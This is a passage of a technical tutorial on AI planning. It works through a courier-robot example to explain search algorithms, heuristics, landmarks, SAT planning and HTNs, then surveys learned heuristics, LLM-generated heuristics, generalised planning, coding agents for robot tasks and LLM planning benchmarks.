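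Some planners, including the one described in *The LAMA Planner* (Richter and Westphal, 2014), then group atoms that exclude each other. The robot is always in exactly one room, so one variable with five values can replace the five `at` atoms. The parcel's place needs six values (five rooms and the gripper), and the Lab's cleanliness needs two. The atom `free` needs no variable, because it is true exactly when the robot isn't holding the parcel. These variables allow 60 combinations, 50 of them reachable, compared with 131,072 for the raw atoms.

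### Searching forwards

The most direct way to find a plan is to start from the initial state and try actions:

```
open = [initial state]
while open is not empty:
    take a state s from open
    if s satisfies the goal: return the actions that led to s
    for each ground action applicable in s:
        compute the next state
        if it is new, add it to open
return "no plan"
```

From the courier's initial state, three actions are applicable: pick(p,Store), move(Store,Lab) and move(Store,Hall). If the planner always takes the oldest state in the list, it works through 17 states within three actions of the start before it reaches the fourth layer, which contains the goal. This is manageable here but would be impractical with twenty parcels, so nearly everything that follows is about which state to take next.

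### Searching backwards

*Regression* starts from the goal and asks what had to be true one action earlier. Bonet and Geffner (2001), in *Planning as heuristic search*, give the rule. An action a can come last before a set of subgoals s if it adds at least one atom in s and deletes none of them. The subgoals before it are:

s′ = (s ∖ Add(a)) ∪ Pre(a)

For the courier, s is {in(p,Office)}. Only drop(p,Office) adds that atom. Taking away what it adds and putting in its preconditions gives {at(Office), holding(p)}.

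Continuing with move(Lab,Office), move(Store,Lab) and pick(p,Store) leads to {at(Store), in(p,Store), free}. All three atoms hold initially, so the planner has a plan, in reverse order. (The link atoms are always true, so they can stay out of the sets.)

Each set stands for every state that contains it, but some sets describe no possible state. Pick(p,Store) also adds holding(p), so the planner can use it to apply the rule to {at(Office), holding(p)}. The result is {at(Office), at(Store), in(p,Store), free}, which puts the robot in two rooms at once. Bonet and Geffner's regression planner, HSPr, therefore finds some, though not all, of the pairs of atoms that can never hold together, called *mutexes* (from "mutually exclusive"), and discards any set that contains one it has found.

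Regression handles the clean Lab well. If the goal is in(p,Office) ∧ clean(Lab), then clean(Lab) remains a subgoal at every step. Any move into the Lab would delete it, so the rule excludes those moves and the search cannot complete a route through the Lab.

Neither direction is better in general. Bonet and Geffner compared HSPr, a backward planner, with HSP2, a forward planner that used the same estimates. On package-delivery problems HSPr took about a quarter of the time, because it could compute the cost of each atom once, from the initial state, instead of recomputing it for every state. On the Tower of Hanoi, HSP2 solved all six problems and HSPr only three. In a domain about changing flat tyres, HSPr solved one of three problems at first, and all three once the researchers let it look for more mutexes. Haslum entered forward and backward versions of an optimal planner in a competition,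 citing evidence that some domains suit one direction and some the other.

### How hard planning is

Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, proved that deciding whether a ground task has a plan is PSPACE-complete. This means an algorithm can decide the question using memory that grows only polynomially with the task's size, and every other problem solvable in such memory can be rewritten as a planning task.

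The shortest plan can be exponentially long. For example, the Tower of Hanoi with n discs needs 2ⁿ − 1 moves. The algorithm still needs only modest memory because it does not store the plan. To test whether one state can lead to another within 2ᵏ steps, it tries every possible state as a halfway point and tests each half in turn, reusing the same memory. For the courier's 17 atoms, it would store fewer than 900 bits of states at any time, but it could need about 2³⁰⁶ tests, so nobody uses it as a planner.

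The problem remains hard even when actions are simple. *Complexity Results for Planning* (Bylander, 1991) reports that it stays PSPACE-complete when each action has at most two positive preconditions and two effects, which is fewer than the courier's pick action has. Planning directly from schemata is harder still in the worst case. *AI Planning* (Chen, Verma and colleagues, 2024) cites a proof that it is EXPSPACE-complete, because a short schema can stand for exponentially many ground actions.

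These results imply that no planner can be fast on every possible task, unless most computer scientists are wrong about complexity theory. But very little follows from them about any particular domain. For example, a short program can solve every courier task, with any number of parcels, by finding routes and delivering the parcels one at a time. Hoffmann and Nebel observed that in almost all the benchmark domains of their time, a program could in principle find some plan in polynomial time. The practical question is whether a general planner can exploit the structure that makes these domains easy without anyone pointing it out.

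### Ignoring delete effects

A heuristic estimates how far a state is from the goal. A person can design one by hand for a puzzle such as Rubik's Cube, but a general planner has to derive it from the schemata. The usual method is to solve an easier version of the task, the *delete relaxation*, in which actions have no delete effects. In this version, the courier is still in the Store after driving to the Lab, and its gripper is still free after it picks up the parcel.

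With positive preconditions and goals, any real plan also works in the relaxed task, since extra atoms can't make a precondition false. The cheapest relaxed plan therefore never costs more than the cheapest real one. Unfortunately, finding the cheapest relaxed plan is NP-hard, so planners approximate it. Bonet and Geffner estimate the cost g(q) of making each atom q true from a state s:

- g(q) = 0 if q is true in s.
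- Otherwise, g(q) = the minimum of 1 + g(Pre(a)) over all actions a that add q.

The cost of a set of preconditions, or of a goal with several atoms, can be either the maximum of the atoms' costs, which gives the heuristic h-max, or their sum, which gives h-add. For the courier's initial state:

| Atom | Cheapest action that adds it | Cost in h-max | Cost in h-add |
|---|---|---|---|
| at(Store), in(p,Store), free, clean(Lab) | (already true) | 0 | 0 |
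| at(Lab) | move(Store,Lab) | 1 | 1 |
| at(Hall) | move(Store,Hall) | 1 | 1 |
| holding(p) | pick(p,Store) | 1 | 1 |
| at(Office) | move(Lab,Office) | 2 | 2 |
| at(Garage) | move(Hall,Garage) | 2 | 2 |
| in(p,Office) | drop(p,Office) | 1 + max(2, 1) = 3 | 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 |

H-max counts only the precondition that is hardest to achieve, so it leaves out the pick. It never overestimates, a property called *admissibility*. H-add can overestimate because it counts an action twice if two subgoals depend on it.

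FF avoids the double counting by extracting a relaxed plan. It works backwards from the goal, chooses an action for each atom it needs and counts each action once. For the courier it chooses drop(p,Office), move(Lab,Office), move(Store,Lab) and pick(p,Store), so the estimate is 4, which is also the number of actions in the shortest real plan.

Other goals give less accurate results:

| Goal | h-max | h-add | Relaxed plan | True cost |
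|---|---|---|---|---|
| in(p,Office) | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| in(p,Office) ∧ clean(Lab) | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| in(p,Office) ∧ at(Office) | 3 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| in(p,Office) ∧ at(Store) | 3 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Two parcels from the Store to the Office | 3 | 8 | 6 | 10 |

Adding clean(Lab) raises the true cost to 5 but doesn't change any of the estimates. The relaxed plan still drives through the Lab, and the Lab stays clean because the relaxation ignores the deletion of clean(Lab). The relaxation also lets the courier count as back in the Store without a return trip and carry two parcels in a gripper made for one. In the third row, h-add counts the drive to the Office twice.

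The search corrects the error about the Lab when it reaches a state in which the robot has entered the Lab. In that state, clean(Lab) is false and no action can add it, so even the relaxed task has no plan and the planner discards the state.

### Greedy search and A*

*Greedy best-first search* always takes the state with the lowest estimate, h. *A\** takes the state with the lowest f = g + h, where g is the cost of the actions so far. If h is admissible, the first plan that A* returns is optimal.

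With the goal in(p,Office) ∧ clean(Lab) and relaxed-plan estimates, both searches begin with pick(p,Store), which lowers h from 4 to 3. They discard the move into the Lab and take the parcel to the Hall, where h is still 3. The estimate then falls to 2 in the Garage and 1 in the Office. For A*, f rises from 4 to 5 in the Hall, which shows that the first estimate was too low. Both searches expand five states before they reach the goal, and both return the plan with the longer route.

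A difference appears when actions have different costs. Suppose the goal is just in(p,Office) and the ramp from the Lab to the Office costs 4, while every other action costs 1. The short way then costs 7 and the long way 5. If h still counts actions, greedy search follows it down through the Lab (4, 3, 2, 1, 0) and returns the plan that costs 7. A* uses the same estimates and does better:

| State | g | h | f |
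|---|---|---|---|
| In the Store with the parcel | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| In the Lab with the parcel | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| In the Office, having come through the Lab | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| In the Hall with the parcel | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| In the Garage with the parcel | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| In the Office, having come through the Garage | 4 | 1 | 5 |

A* expands the Lab state, from which the ramp leads to a state with f = 7, and then goes back to expand the Hall state, which has a lower f of 5.

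A* takes a lot of computation on large tasks because it must examine every state that might still lead to a better plan. Weighted A* is a compromise that uses f = g + W × h. With an admissible heuristic, it finds a plan whose cost is at most W times the optimum. Bonet and Geffner set W to 5 in HSP2, but they used the h-add heuristic, which isn't admissible, so the bound didn't apply. With W set to 1, the planner failed on most of their package-delivery problems.

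FF uses *enforced hill-climbing*. From the current state, it searches breadth-first for any state with a strictly lower h, commits to the actions that lead there, and repeats the process from that state. In the clean-Lab task, after the pick, it has to search two actions ahead, past the Hall, to find a lower h. Because enforced hill-climbing never backtracks on the actions it has committed to, it can get stuck. FF then starts over with greedy best-first search.

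Optimal planning needs better admissible estimates than h-max, and Chen and colleagues describe several families of them. Some, such as LM-cut, come from the delete relaxation. Others keep the deletions but merge states, for example by tracking one parcel and ignoring the rest. *Cost partitioning* divides each action's cost among several estimates, so that the planner can add the estimates without overestimating.

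Another approach to optimal planning, *symbolic search*, needs no estimates. It stores whole sets of states as compact decision diagrams and expands each set at once. In *Symbolic Search for Optimal Planning with Expressive Extensions*, Speck (2022) found that symbolic search without a heuristic was about as good as the best heuristic methods. He also proved that adding a heuristic can make symbolic search exponentially worse, even if the heuristic is perfect.

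### Landmarks and LAMA

A *landmark* is a condition that must be true at some point in every valid plan. For the courier, holding(p) and at(Office) are landmarks, but at(Lab) isn't, because the robot can take the other route.

Deciding whether an atom is a landmark is as hard as planning itself, so planners look only for those that are easy to find. The method that Richter and Westphal use starts from the goal and works back:

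1. Only drop(p,Office) adds in(p,Office), so its preconditions, at(Office) and holding(p), are landmarks.
2. The first pick must take place in the Store, because the parcel can't be anywhere else before the robot has held it. That makes at(Store), in(p,Store) and free landmarks too.
3. The robot enters the Office from the Lab or the Garage, so "at(Lab) or at(Garage)" is a landmark, although neither atom is one alone.

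The planner also looks for a sensible order. If the robot went to the Office first, it would have to leave again to fetch the parcel, so holding(p) should come before at(Office).

The landmark heuristic counts the landmarks that a path hasn't yet reached in a suitable order, plus any that it will need again. In the courier's initial state the count is 4, and picking up the parcel reduces it to 3. If the robot instead drives to the Office with an empty gripper, the count rises to 5, because the Office visit came too early to count and the robot now needs to be in the Store again and then in the Lab or the Garage again.

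On its own, this heuristic did worse than relaxed plans. LAMA, which won its section of the 2008 planning competition, combines the two. It keeps a separate queue of states for each heuristic and takes states from the queues in turn, so the search may still make progress with one heuristic when the other's estimate stops improving. Each heuristic also marks *preferred* actions, such as those that reach the next landmark or belong to the relaxed plan. States reached by preferred actions go into additional queues, and whenever either estimate improves on its best value so far, LAMA gives these queues priority for the next thousand or so states.

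After a quick greedy search has found a first plan, LAMA spends its remaining time on weighted A* searches with decreasing weights, starting each from the initial state. Restarting repeats some work, but a search that continued from the previous one would spend most of its time near the end of the old plan, even though the mistake may have been the first action.

The competition gave each solved task a score equal to the cost of the best known plan divided by the cost of the planner's own plan. When Richter and Westphal recalculated the scores for the 270 tasks, LAMA had 227 points and the next planner, a version of FF that ignored costs, had 169. On a computer a hundred times slower, LAMA would still have led with 183 points.

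Comparing versions of LAMA helps show how its features contributed to its win. With relaxed plans alone, including action costs in the estimates reduced the score from 220 to 201 because the planner solved fewer tasks. Adding landmarks raised the score to 227, but the version with landmarks that ignored costs scored 229. So landmarks mainly made up for the loss caused by including costs. These results are from 2008 and may not hold for newer planners or domains, but they are a good reason to test a planner with simple estimates first.

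### Planning graphs and satisfiability

Graphplan, which Blum and Furst introduced in 1995, builds a graph of alternating layers. The first layer contains the atoms of the initial state, the second contains the actions those atoms allow, and the third contains all the atoms that could be true after one step. Unlike the delete relaxation, Graphplan also marks mutexes, which are pairs of actions or atoms in the same layer that exclude each other. Two actions exclude each other if one deletes something the other needs or adds, or if a precondition of one excludes a precondition of the other. Two atoms exclude each other if every way of achieving one excludes every way of achieving the other.

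In the courier task, the robot can't pick up the parcel and drive to the Lab in the same first step, because driving deletes at(Store), which the pickup needs. After one step, either holding(p) or at(Lab) can be true, but not both. This conflict carries into later levels of the graph, so the robot can be in the Office with the parcel only after three steps. As a result, in(p,Office) first appears after four steps, whereas h-max estimated three.

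Once the goal atoms appear without a mutex between them, Graphplan searches backwards through the layers for a plan. If it finds none, it adds another layer. It has to do this when clean(Lab) is part of the goal. After three steps the robot can be in the Office with the parcel (through the Lab), or in the Office with the Lab clean (through the Garage, leaving the parcel behind). Any two of these atoms can hold together, but all three cannot yet, so Graphplan searches at four steps, fails, and succeeds at five.

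Kautz and Selman's method, *planning as satisfiability*, passes the search to a general-purpose logic solver. It fixes a number of steps, k, and creates a true-or-false variable for every atom at every moment and every action at every step. With 13 atoms, 20 actions and k = 4, the courier needs 13 × 5 + 20 × 4 = 145 variables. Clauses then state the rules:

- The initial atoms hold at moment 0 and the goal holds at moment k.
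- An action's preconditions hold just before it and its effects just after it. For example, drop(p,Office) at the last step implies holding(p) at moment 3.
- An atom changes only if some action at that step changes it.
- Conflicting actions don't happen at the same step.

The solver reports no solution for k = 1, 2 or 3. At k = 4 it finds an assignment, and the action variables that are true in it give the plan. A failure at one value of k shows only that no plan is that short.

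Both methods minimise the number of steps, not actions, so they suit tasks in which many actions can happen at once. According to Hoffmann and Nebel, Kautz and Selman predicted in 1999 that logic solvers would improve so quickly that research on planning methods would become superfluous. But heuristic search had already done well at the 1998 competition. In the first round, Bonet and Geffner's planner HSP solved 82 of 140 problems, while its three rivals, which all used planning graphs or satisfiability, each solved 63 or 64. HSP was often slower, though, and in the second round one of those rivals beat it by 11 problems to 9.

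### Width-based search

Every heuristic so far estimates distance to the goal. Width-based search, which Lipovetzky and Geffner introduced, instead gives priority to states that contain something new. In its simplest form, it searches breadth-first and keeps a state only if it contains a combination of k atoms that no earlier state contained.

With k = 1, the search fails on the courier problem. It keeps the state where the robot first holds the parcel and the state where the robot first reaches the Lab without it, because each contains a new atom. When the search then generates the state where the robot is in the Lab with the parcel, at(Lab) and holding(p) have both occurred before, so it discards that state. With k = 2, the pair at(Lab) and holding(p) is new, and the search finds the four-action plan. If the Lab has to stay clean, k must be 3, for the same reason that pairs were not enough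 in Graphplan.

With n atoms and k = 2, the search keeps at most about n²/2 states, however large the whole state space is. This limit rises steeply with k. Chen and colleagues group these algorithms with heuristics that reward novelty. Planners often combine novelty with an ordinary estimate of the distance to the goal.

### Hierarchical task networks

People who know a job can often say how to break it into smaller jobs. A *hierarchical task network* (HTN) planner takes such instructions, called *methods*, as part of its input. For the courier they might be:

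```
deliver(p,y):
    if the parcel is in room x:
        go(x), pick(p,x), go(y), drop(p,y)

go(y):
    if the robot is in y: do nothing
    otherwise: move to a neighbouring room that isn't the Lab,
               then go(y)
```

The planner starts with deliver(p,Office) and keeps replacing tasks with the steps of a suitable method until only ground actions remain. It must still check every precondition. Here it returns the five-action plan through the Hall and the Garage.

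The four-action plan would also put the parcel in the Office, but no sequence of approved decompositions produces it, so the planner can't return it. This restriction is useful when an organisation has procedures that a plan must follow, and good methods can greatly reduce search. But if someone locks the Garage, the planner reports failure, even when the person waiting for the parcel would accept a dirty Lab. Methods can call themselves, as go does, and in general no algorithm can decide whether an HTN task has a solution.

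### Choosing a method

| What you need | Method to try first | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Any valid plan, soon | Greedy best-first search with relaxed plans and landmarks | The plan may be needlessly expensive |
| A plan that improves while you wait | Weighted A* with restarts, as in LAMA | It may run out of time before reaching the optimum |
| A cheapest plan | A* with an admissible heuristic, or symbolic search | Far more time and memory |
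| The fewest steps, with actions in parallel | Planning as satisfiability | Long plans need very large formulas |
| A way past misleading estimates | Width-based search | Goals that need several atoms at once are costly |
| Only plans that follow approved procedures | An HTN planner | Somebody has to write the methods |

The relative performance of these methods varies so much between domains that it is worth running two or three of them on a sample of real tasks.

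### Signs of trouble

If memory use climbs before the search has started, grounding is the likely cause. The truck-loading schema from the first section has three parameters and produces 45 million ground actions. A modeller could split it into three schemata with two parameters each: choose a truck and a location, lift a container there, and place that container on the chosen truck. This gives 180,000 + 180,000 + 62,500 = 422,500 ground actions, less than 1 per cent of the original number, although each loading now takes three actions. The modeller could instead use a *lifted* planner, which works on the schemata directly.

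Another symptom is a *plateau*, where the search expands thousands of states while its best estimate stays the same. Zero-cost actions are one cause. Richter and Westphal mention a domain in which all actions except one have zero cost, so an estimate of cost alone can give almost every state the same value. Counting actions as well as costs helps, as does adding a second heuristic or preferring novel states. A heuristic learned from similar tasks may also help.

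*Dead ends*, states from which no plan can reach the goal, are harder to recognise. As *The Metric-FF Planning System* (2011) points out, the relaxation can give such a state a finite estimate. Suppose the modeller represents the courier's battery with one atom for each level, and every move uses one unit. The robot is in the Store beside the parcel with one unit left, but the Office is two moves away. In the relaxed task the first move doesn't delete the atom for the last unit, so the robot can use that unit again, and the estimate is 4, the same as with a full battery. A planner can fill its queue with states like this one, which look promising but can't lead to the goal. When actions use up something that no action replaces, a planner that commits early, as enforced hill-climbing does, needs a complete search to fall back on.

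## Using learning to guide the search

A general planner starts from scratch on every task, even if it has already solved many similar ones. This is wasteful when its heuristic has the same error each time. For example, relaxed plans let the courier carry any number of parcels at once. With twenty parcels to take from the Store to the Office, the relaxed plan has 42 actions but the shortest real plan has 118.

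Small tasks are enough to show the true pattern. One parcel takes 4 actions, two take 10 and three take 16, so n parcels take 6n − 2. A system that learns this formula from tasks with up to three parcels can give an exact estimate for twenty, with no change to the domain model.

### Heuristics and policies

A learned *heuristic* replaces an estimate such as h-add. The planner still checks every precondition, so a bad estimate can't produce an invalid plan. Greedy best-first search can also recover from a bad estimate if it has enough time and memory, because it keeps the states it hasn't tried yet.

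A learned *policy* chooses each action without searching. This is fast, since a plan of 118 actions takes only 118 decisions, but the policy has no alternatives to return to. For example, a policy trained only on tasks with one parcel has no training examples in which the robot is in the Office with an empty gripper and another parcel to fetch. In that state, it might send the robot back and forth between the Lab and the Office forever.

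Every action in that loop is applicable, so checking preconditions won't reveal the problem. Before the robot moves, a separate program can run the policy on the domain model and check that each action is applicable, that no state repeats and that the run reaches the goal. If the run passes these checks, the recorded actions are a valid plan.

### Turning a task into a graph

Tasks in one domain have different numbers of objects, but most learning methods need inputs of a fixed size. One solution is to turn each state and its goal into a graph like those in the Planetarium test, with edges connecting atoms to their objects. *Symmetry-Invariant Novelty Heuristics via Unsupervised Weisfeiler-Leman Features* (2025) describes how to extract features from such a graph with the Weisfeiler-Leman algorithm:

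1. Give each node a colour that represents its label, such as "object" or "unmet goal with the predicate in".
2. Give each node a new colour that represents its old colour and those of its neighbours.
3. Repeat step 2 for a fixed number of rounds.
4. Count how often each colour has appeared.

After one round, a parcel waiting in the Store has a colour that means "object with a current location and an unmet goal", while a parcel in the gripper has a different colour. The number of nodes with the first colour is therefore the number of parcels still waiting. When the robot is in the Store with an empty gripper, simple regression on this count can recover the formula 6n − 2.

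A graph neural network is similar, but each node has a list of numbers instead of a colour, and training determines how neighbours change those numbers. The simpler method often does better. According to *On Sample-Efficient Generalized Planning via Learned Transition Models* (2026), Weisfeiler-Leman features with simple regression can match or exceed graph networks with orders of magnitude less computation. *Graph Learning for Numeric Planning* (2024) reports that such models generalise well from little training data and have interpretable features.

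*Weisfeiler-Leman Features for Planning* (2025) notes that a standard graph network can't distinguish two graphs if the Weisfeiler-Leman algorithm can't, so both methods miss some of the same differences between tasks. Suppose a building has two floors with two rooms each. A door joins the rooms on each floor, and a lift connects all four. There is one parcel on each floor, and the robot is in the lift. In the first task, each parcel has to go to the room next door. In the second, each has to go to the empty room on the other floor. The shortest plan has 9 actions for the first task and 10 for the second, but the colour counts are identical however many rounds the algorithm runs. In both tasks, the colours show that each parcel's room is next door to some parcel's destination, but not which parcel's.

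Logicians describe this limit using C₂, a logic that allows counting but only two variables. "The parcel's destination is next door to its current room" relates three objects, so it needs a third variable. In *Learning General Optimal Policies with Graph Neural Networks* (2021), Ståhlberg, Bonet and Geffner found that networks learned optimal policies in domains where C₂ was sufficient, but not in those that needed three variables. In *Learning Generalized Policies Without Supervision Using GNNs* (2022), they overcame this limit by adding derived atoms to the states, such as one that is true when a parcel's destination is next door. They also stopped requiring optimal policies, since many domains have no general optimal policy.

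A network can also process pairs of objects instead of single ones, but 100 objects make 10,000 ordered pairs. *Learning More Expressive General Policies for Classical Planning Domains* (2024) discusses this approach. C₂ may also overstate what some networks can do, since *Relational GNNs Cannot Learn C₂ Features for Planning* (2025) shows that the features of one widely used design don't correspond to C₂.

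The number of rounds or network layers also limits how far information can travel. In this graph, adjacent rooms are two edges apart, so after four rounds nothing more than two rooms away can affect a room's colour. A heuristic that worked in small buildings may therefore give the same estimate to many different states in a large one, creating a plateau in the search.

### The 2023 competition

The learning track of the 2023 International Planning Competition tested whether learning of this kind could beat general planners. Under the competition's rules (IPC, 2023), each team submitted a program that learns and a program that plans, without knowing which domains the organisers would use. A planner that returned an invalid plan lost all its points for that domain, and the organisers disqualified any planner that did so in more than one domain.

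*IPC 2023* (Seipp and Segovia-Aguas, 2023) gives the details and results. In each of ten domains, the learner had 24 hours to learn from about 99 easy tasks. The planner then had 30 minutes for each of 90 new tasks, many of them far larger. In block stacking, easy tasks had at most 30 blocks and hard ones had 160 to 500. Each solved task earned up to one point, depending on the plan's cost.

| System | What it learns | Score out of 900 |
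|---|---|---|
| Fast Downward Stone Soup (baseline) | Nothing | 574.1 |
| LAMA (baseline) | Nothing | 517.6 |
| GOFAI | Which ground actions a plan is likely to need | 508.5 |
| HUZAR | Which transitions are good, using a graph network | 467.0 |
| Fast Downward SMAC (baseline) | Planner settings | 445.7 |
| Vanir | Policies that break a task into simpler parts | 342.6 |
| Muninn | The value of each state, using a graph network | 226.3 |
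| ASNets | A neural-network policy | 29.1 |

GOFAI won the track, but two planners that learned nothing scored higher. A sixth entrant, NPGP, failed to learn anything in these domains.

Some planners beat LAMA in individual domains, although the totals don't show this. Vanir learned something in only five domains, but in Ferry, which involves moving cars between locations, it scored 76.3 to LAMA's 64.0. GOFAI scored 34.4 to LAMA's 12.0 in the tile-painting domain. Muninn scored low partly because its designers had optimised it for graphics processors, while the organisers ran everything on a single CPU core.

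Failure on larger tasks was clearest in Spanner, where an agent walks down a one-way corridor, collects spanners and tightens nuts at the end. GOFAI and HUZAR both scored 30.0, the same as LAMA. A planner would get that score by solving the 30 easy tasks optimally and no others. GOFAI also risks leaving out an action that every plan needs, which would make the remaining task unsolvable.

Learned heuristics have improved since then. *Return to Tradition* (2024) presents WL-GOOSE, which uses Weisfeiler-Leman features and matched or beat LAMA in four domains.

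### Heuristics written by a language model

A language model can write a heuristic as ordinary code. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, gave each language model the domain file, the smallest and largest training tasks, two sample heuristics for other domains, some of the planner's code and a list of common mistakes. They sent the same prompt 25 times for each domain. They ran each Python function the model returned in a greedy best-first search on the training tasks, with five minutes per task, and kept the one that solved the most tasks, breaking ties by search speed. The language model received no feedback and had no part in solving the test tasks.

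The tests used eight of the ten competition domains, with 90 tasks in each. The best results came from DeepSeek R1, an open reasoning model:

| Heuristic | Planner's language | Tasks solved out of 720 |
|---|---|---|
| None | Python | 120 |
| Relaxed plan | Python | 243 |
| Relaxed plan | C++ | 295 |
| h-add | C++ | 324 |
| WL-GOOSE | C++ | 371 |
| Written by DeepSeek R1 | Python | 373 |

The Python planner, Pyperplan, is a teaching tool and much slower than Fast Downward, which is written in C++. With the relaxed-plan heuristic, Fast Downward solved 52 more tasks than Pyperplan, so DeepSeek's functions would probably solve more tasks in a faster planner too.

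But 40 of the 49 tasks by which they beat h-add came from one domain, Spanner. Delete relaxation does badly there because it lets the agent go back for a spanner it has walked past. DeepSeek's function instead assigns a spanner to each loose nut and adds a large penalty if there aren't enough spanners. In the other seven domains, DeepSeek's functions solved 303 tasks and h-add solved 294. All the heuristics ran in plain greedy search, so the experiment doesn't show that DeepSeek's functions would beat a full planner such as LAMA. The domains are well-known benchmarks that the model had probably encountered in training, which may have helped it.

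The method was cheap, at about 77 cents per domain for DeepSeek R1, but its results depended on the model. Of the functions produced by a much smaller version of R1, 64.5 per cent crashed on every training task, and its selected heuristics solved only 214 tasks. A bad heuristic usually leads to timeouts or long plans. In the tile-painting domain, R1's function solved 4 tasks and h-add solved 14. In an elevator domain, R1's function solved every task, but some of its plans had up to 1,500 actions, while plans found with the relaxed-plan heuristic never had more than 800.

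In *Successor-Generator Planning with LLM-generated Heuristics* (2025), the language model writes its heuristics in Rust. According to Corrêa and colleagues, this earlier approach needs new heuristics for every task, so it uses more resources as the number of tasks grows. Language models can also suggest intermediate states for a planner to reach. *Inspire or Predict?* reports that this worked better than having the model choose among applicable actions.

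### One set of rules for a whole domain

*Generalised planning* looks for a single program or set of rules that solves every task in a domain. In *Generalized Planning as Heuristic Search*, Segovia-Aguas, Jiménez and Jonsson (2023) give the example of stacking blocks by putting every block on the table, then moving each to its final place in a suitable order. They point out that a method that solves training tasks one at a time may overfit, producing solutions that work only on tasks like those.

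Chen, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Satisficing and Optimal Generalised Planning via Goal Regression*, present Moose, which learns rules by regression, the method of working backwards from a goal. Suppose its training task has two parcels, p and q, both in the Store with the robot, and both must go to the Office. Moose takes the goals one at a time:

1. It finds an optimal plan for in(p,Office) alone, which is the usual four actions through the Lab.
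2. It applies regression to the last action, drop(p,Office), and finds that the robot must be in the Office holding p.
3. It replaces the objects with variables and stores a rule: if the robot is in y holding r, and in(r,y) is an unmet goal, drop r.
4. It repeats this for the earlier actions, and each new rule includes all the actions from that point to the end.
5. It starts from the state after p's delivery and does the same for q. The optimal plan now has six actions, because the robot must return to the Store first.

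The last four actions for q give the same rules as before, so Moose ends up with six. In the table below, r is a parcel, x is its original room, y is its destination and z is a room between them. Each rule also requires in(r,y) to be an unmet goal and the links for its moves to exist.

| The robot's situation | Actions |
|---|---|
| In y, holding r | drop(r,y) |
| In z, holding r | move(z,y), drop(r,y) |
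| In x, holding r | move(x,z), move(z,y), drop(r,y) |
| In x with r, gripper free | pick(r,x), move(x,z), move(z,y), drop(r,y) |
| In z, r in x, gripper free | move(z,x), pick(r,x), move(x,z), move(z,y), drop(r,y) |
| In y, r in x, gripper free | move(y,z), move(z,x), pick(r,x), move(x,z), move(z,y), drop(r,y) |

On a new task, Moose applies the rule with the fewest actions that fits the current state, and repeats this until it reaches the goal. With twenty parcels in the Store, it uses the fourth rule once and the sixth rule nineteen times. The resulting plan has 4 + 19 × 6 = 118 actions, which is the minimum.

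If the Office is three links from the Store, none of the rules applies, and Moose stops and reports failure. It would need training examples for each distance. Chen and colleagues removed route-finding from two of their test domains and left domains that need this kind of reasoning to future work.

Goals that interfere with each other cause a more basic problem. If the goal is in(p,Office) ∧ clean(Lab), the fourth rule sends the robot through the Lab. The parcel arrives, but clean(Lab) is no longer true and no rule can restore it. Moose again reports failure, although the five-action plan through the Hall would have worked.

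Moose is guaranteed to work if it has suitable training tasks, the plan for each goal has a fixed maximum length, and the goals are independent, meaning that a planner can achieve them optimally one at a time in any order. To find out how common independence is, Chen and colleagues tried solving competition tasks goal by goal in a random order. Of the 1,184 plans this produced, 590 were valid. In 13 of 38 domains, every plan was valid.

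The results are very good where the assumptions suit the domain. Chen and colleagues trained Moose five times on each of eight classical and four numeric domains. It solved every test task, except that two of the five runs in one domain each missed one. The other planners solved over 20 per cent fewer. Moose's plans were better than LAMA's in five of the classical domains and worse in three. However, the researchers deliberately chose domains where it is easy to find a plan but hard to find an optimal one.

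### Coding agents for robots

As well as choosing actions, robots need to work out grasps, collision-free paths and positions for objects. Doing all of this together is called *task and motion planning*. In *Coding Agents for Generalized Task and Motion Planning Problems*, Merler, Li and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to write reusable programs for 28 simulated environments. The agents were Claude Code with Anthropic's Opus 5, and Codex with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

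In the main experiment, the agents received a task description and access to a simulator, but no action schemata or source code. Each run had a budget of $20. The researchers then froze the program and tested it on 100 new instances without a language model. They did this five times per agent in each environment.

For 16 environments, the benchmarks also included planners with hand-written models and skills. These planners solved 47 per cent of instances on average, compared with 56 per cent for Sol's programs, 82 per cent for Opus's and 95 per cent for Astra's. In the environments with varying numbers of objects, the planners needed 29 seconds of computation per instance, while Opus's programs needed 2.1 seconds and Astra's 0.5. These times exclude writing the programs, which is worthwhile only if the robot will face many similar tasks.

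Much of the agents' advantage came from running experiments. In one environment, the simulator didn't report the position of the robot's hand, so the Opus 5 agent had the robot hold a cube and used the cube's position to calibrate a model of the arm. This reduced the model's typical error from 38.9 to 1.8 millimetres. A simpler system that also used Opus 5 and had the source code, but couldn't run its own tests, solved only 28 per cent of instances across all 28 environments. The Opus 5 agent averaged 74 per cent without the source code and 84 per cent with it.

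The programs act as policies, and since the agents had no explicit domain model, the only way to check a program was to run it. The test instances also came from the same distribution as those available during development, so the study says little about unfamiliar kinds of task. Even so, some programs failed when an instance differed from the cases they handled:

- In a packing task, Opus's best program placed right-angled triangles in fixed positions and had no way to place equilateral ones.
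- In a retrieval task, one of Sol's programs solved all 80 instances that had a spare block on another table, but only 3 of the 20 that didn't.
- In a sorting task, Astra's programs chose a bin for each cube from the cube's position in the simulator's list. This rule worked with four cubes but failed on every instance with twenty.

Moose reports when no rule applies, but a program like the sorting one can carry on and put cubes in the wrong bins. Developers can't tell why it fails from its average success rate of 43 per cent, so they should measure success separately for each number of objects.

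## Having a language model write the plan

The simplest way to use a language model for planning is to give it the task and ask for a list of actions. For the courier, a good model will probably return the four-action plan. With twenty parcels, it has to write 118 actions while keeping track of the robot and every parcel, and one inapplicable action makes the plan invalid.

### The early failures

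PlanBench (Valmeekam et al., 2023) is a benchmark that turns PDDL tasks into English prompts and checks the plans that language models return. Its Mystery Blocksworld domain is ordinary block stacking with the objects and predicates renamed, so a model can't rely on familiar words (*From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans*, 2026).

According to the summary of results in *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, by Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues, the plans often looked plausible but failed the check, especially after renaming. Later work by Valmeekam, Kambhampati and colleagues found that plans got worse when a language model criticised its own work and better when a reliable outside program did so. They also tested OpenAI's o1-preview, an early *reasoning model* (one trained to work through a problem at length before answering). It did much better than older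 models but was still unreliable on larger or renamed tasks, and it recognised only 27 per cent of the unsolvable Blocksworld tasks.

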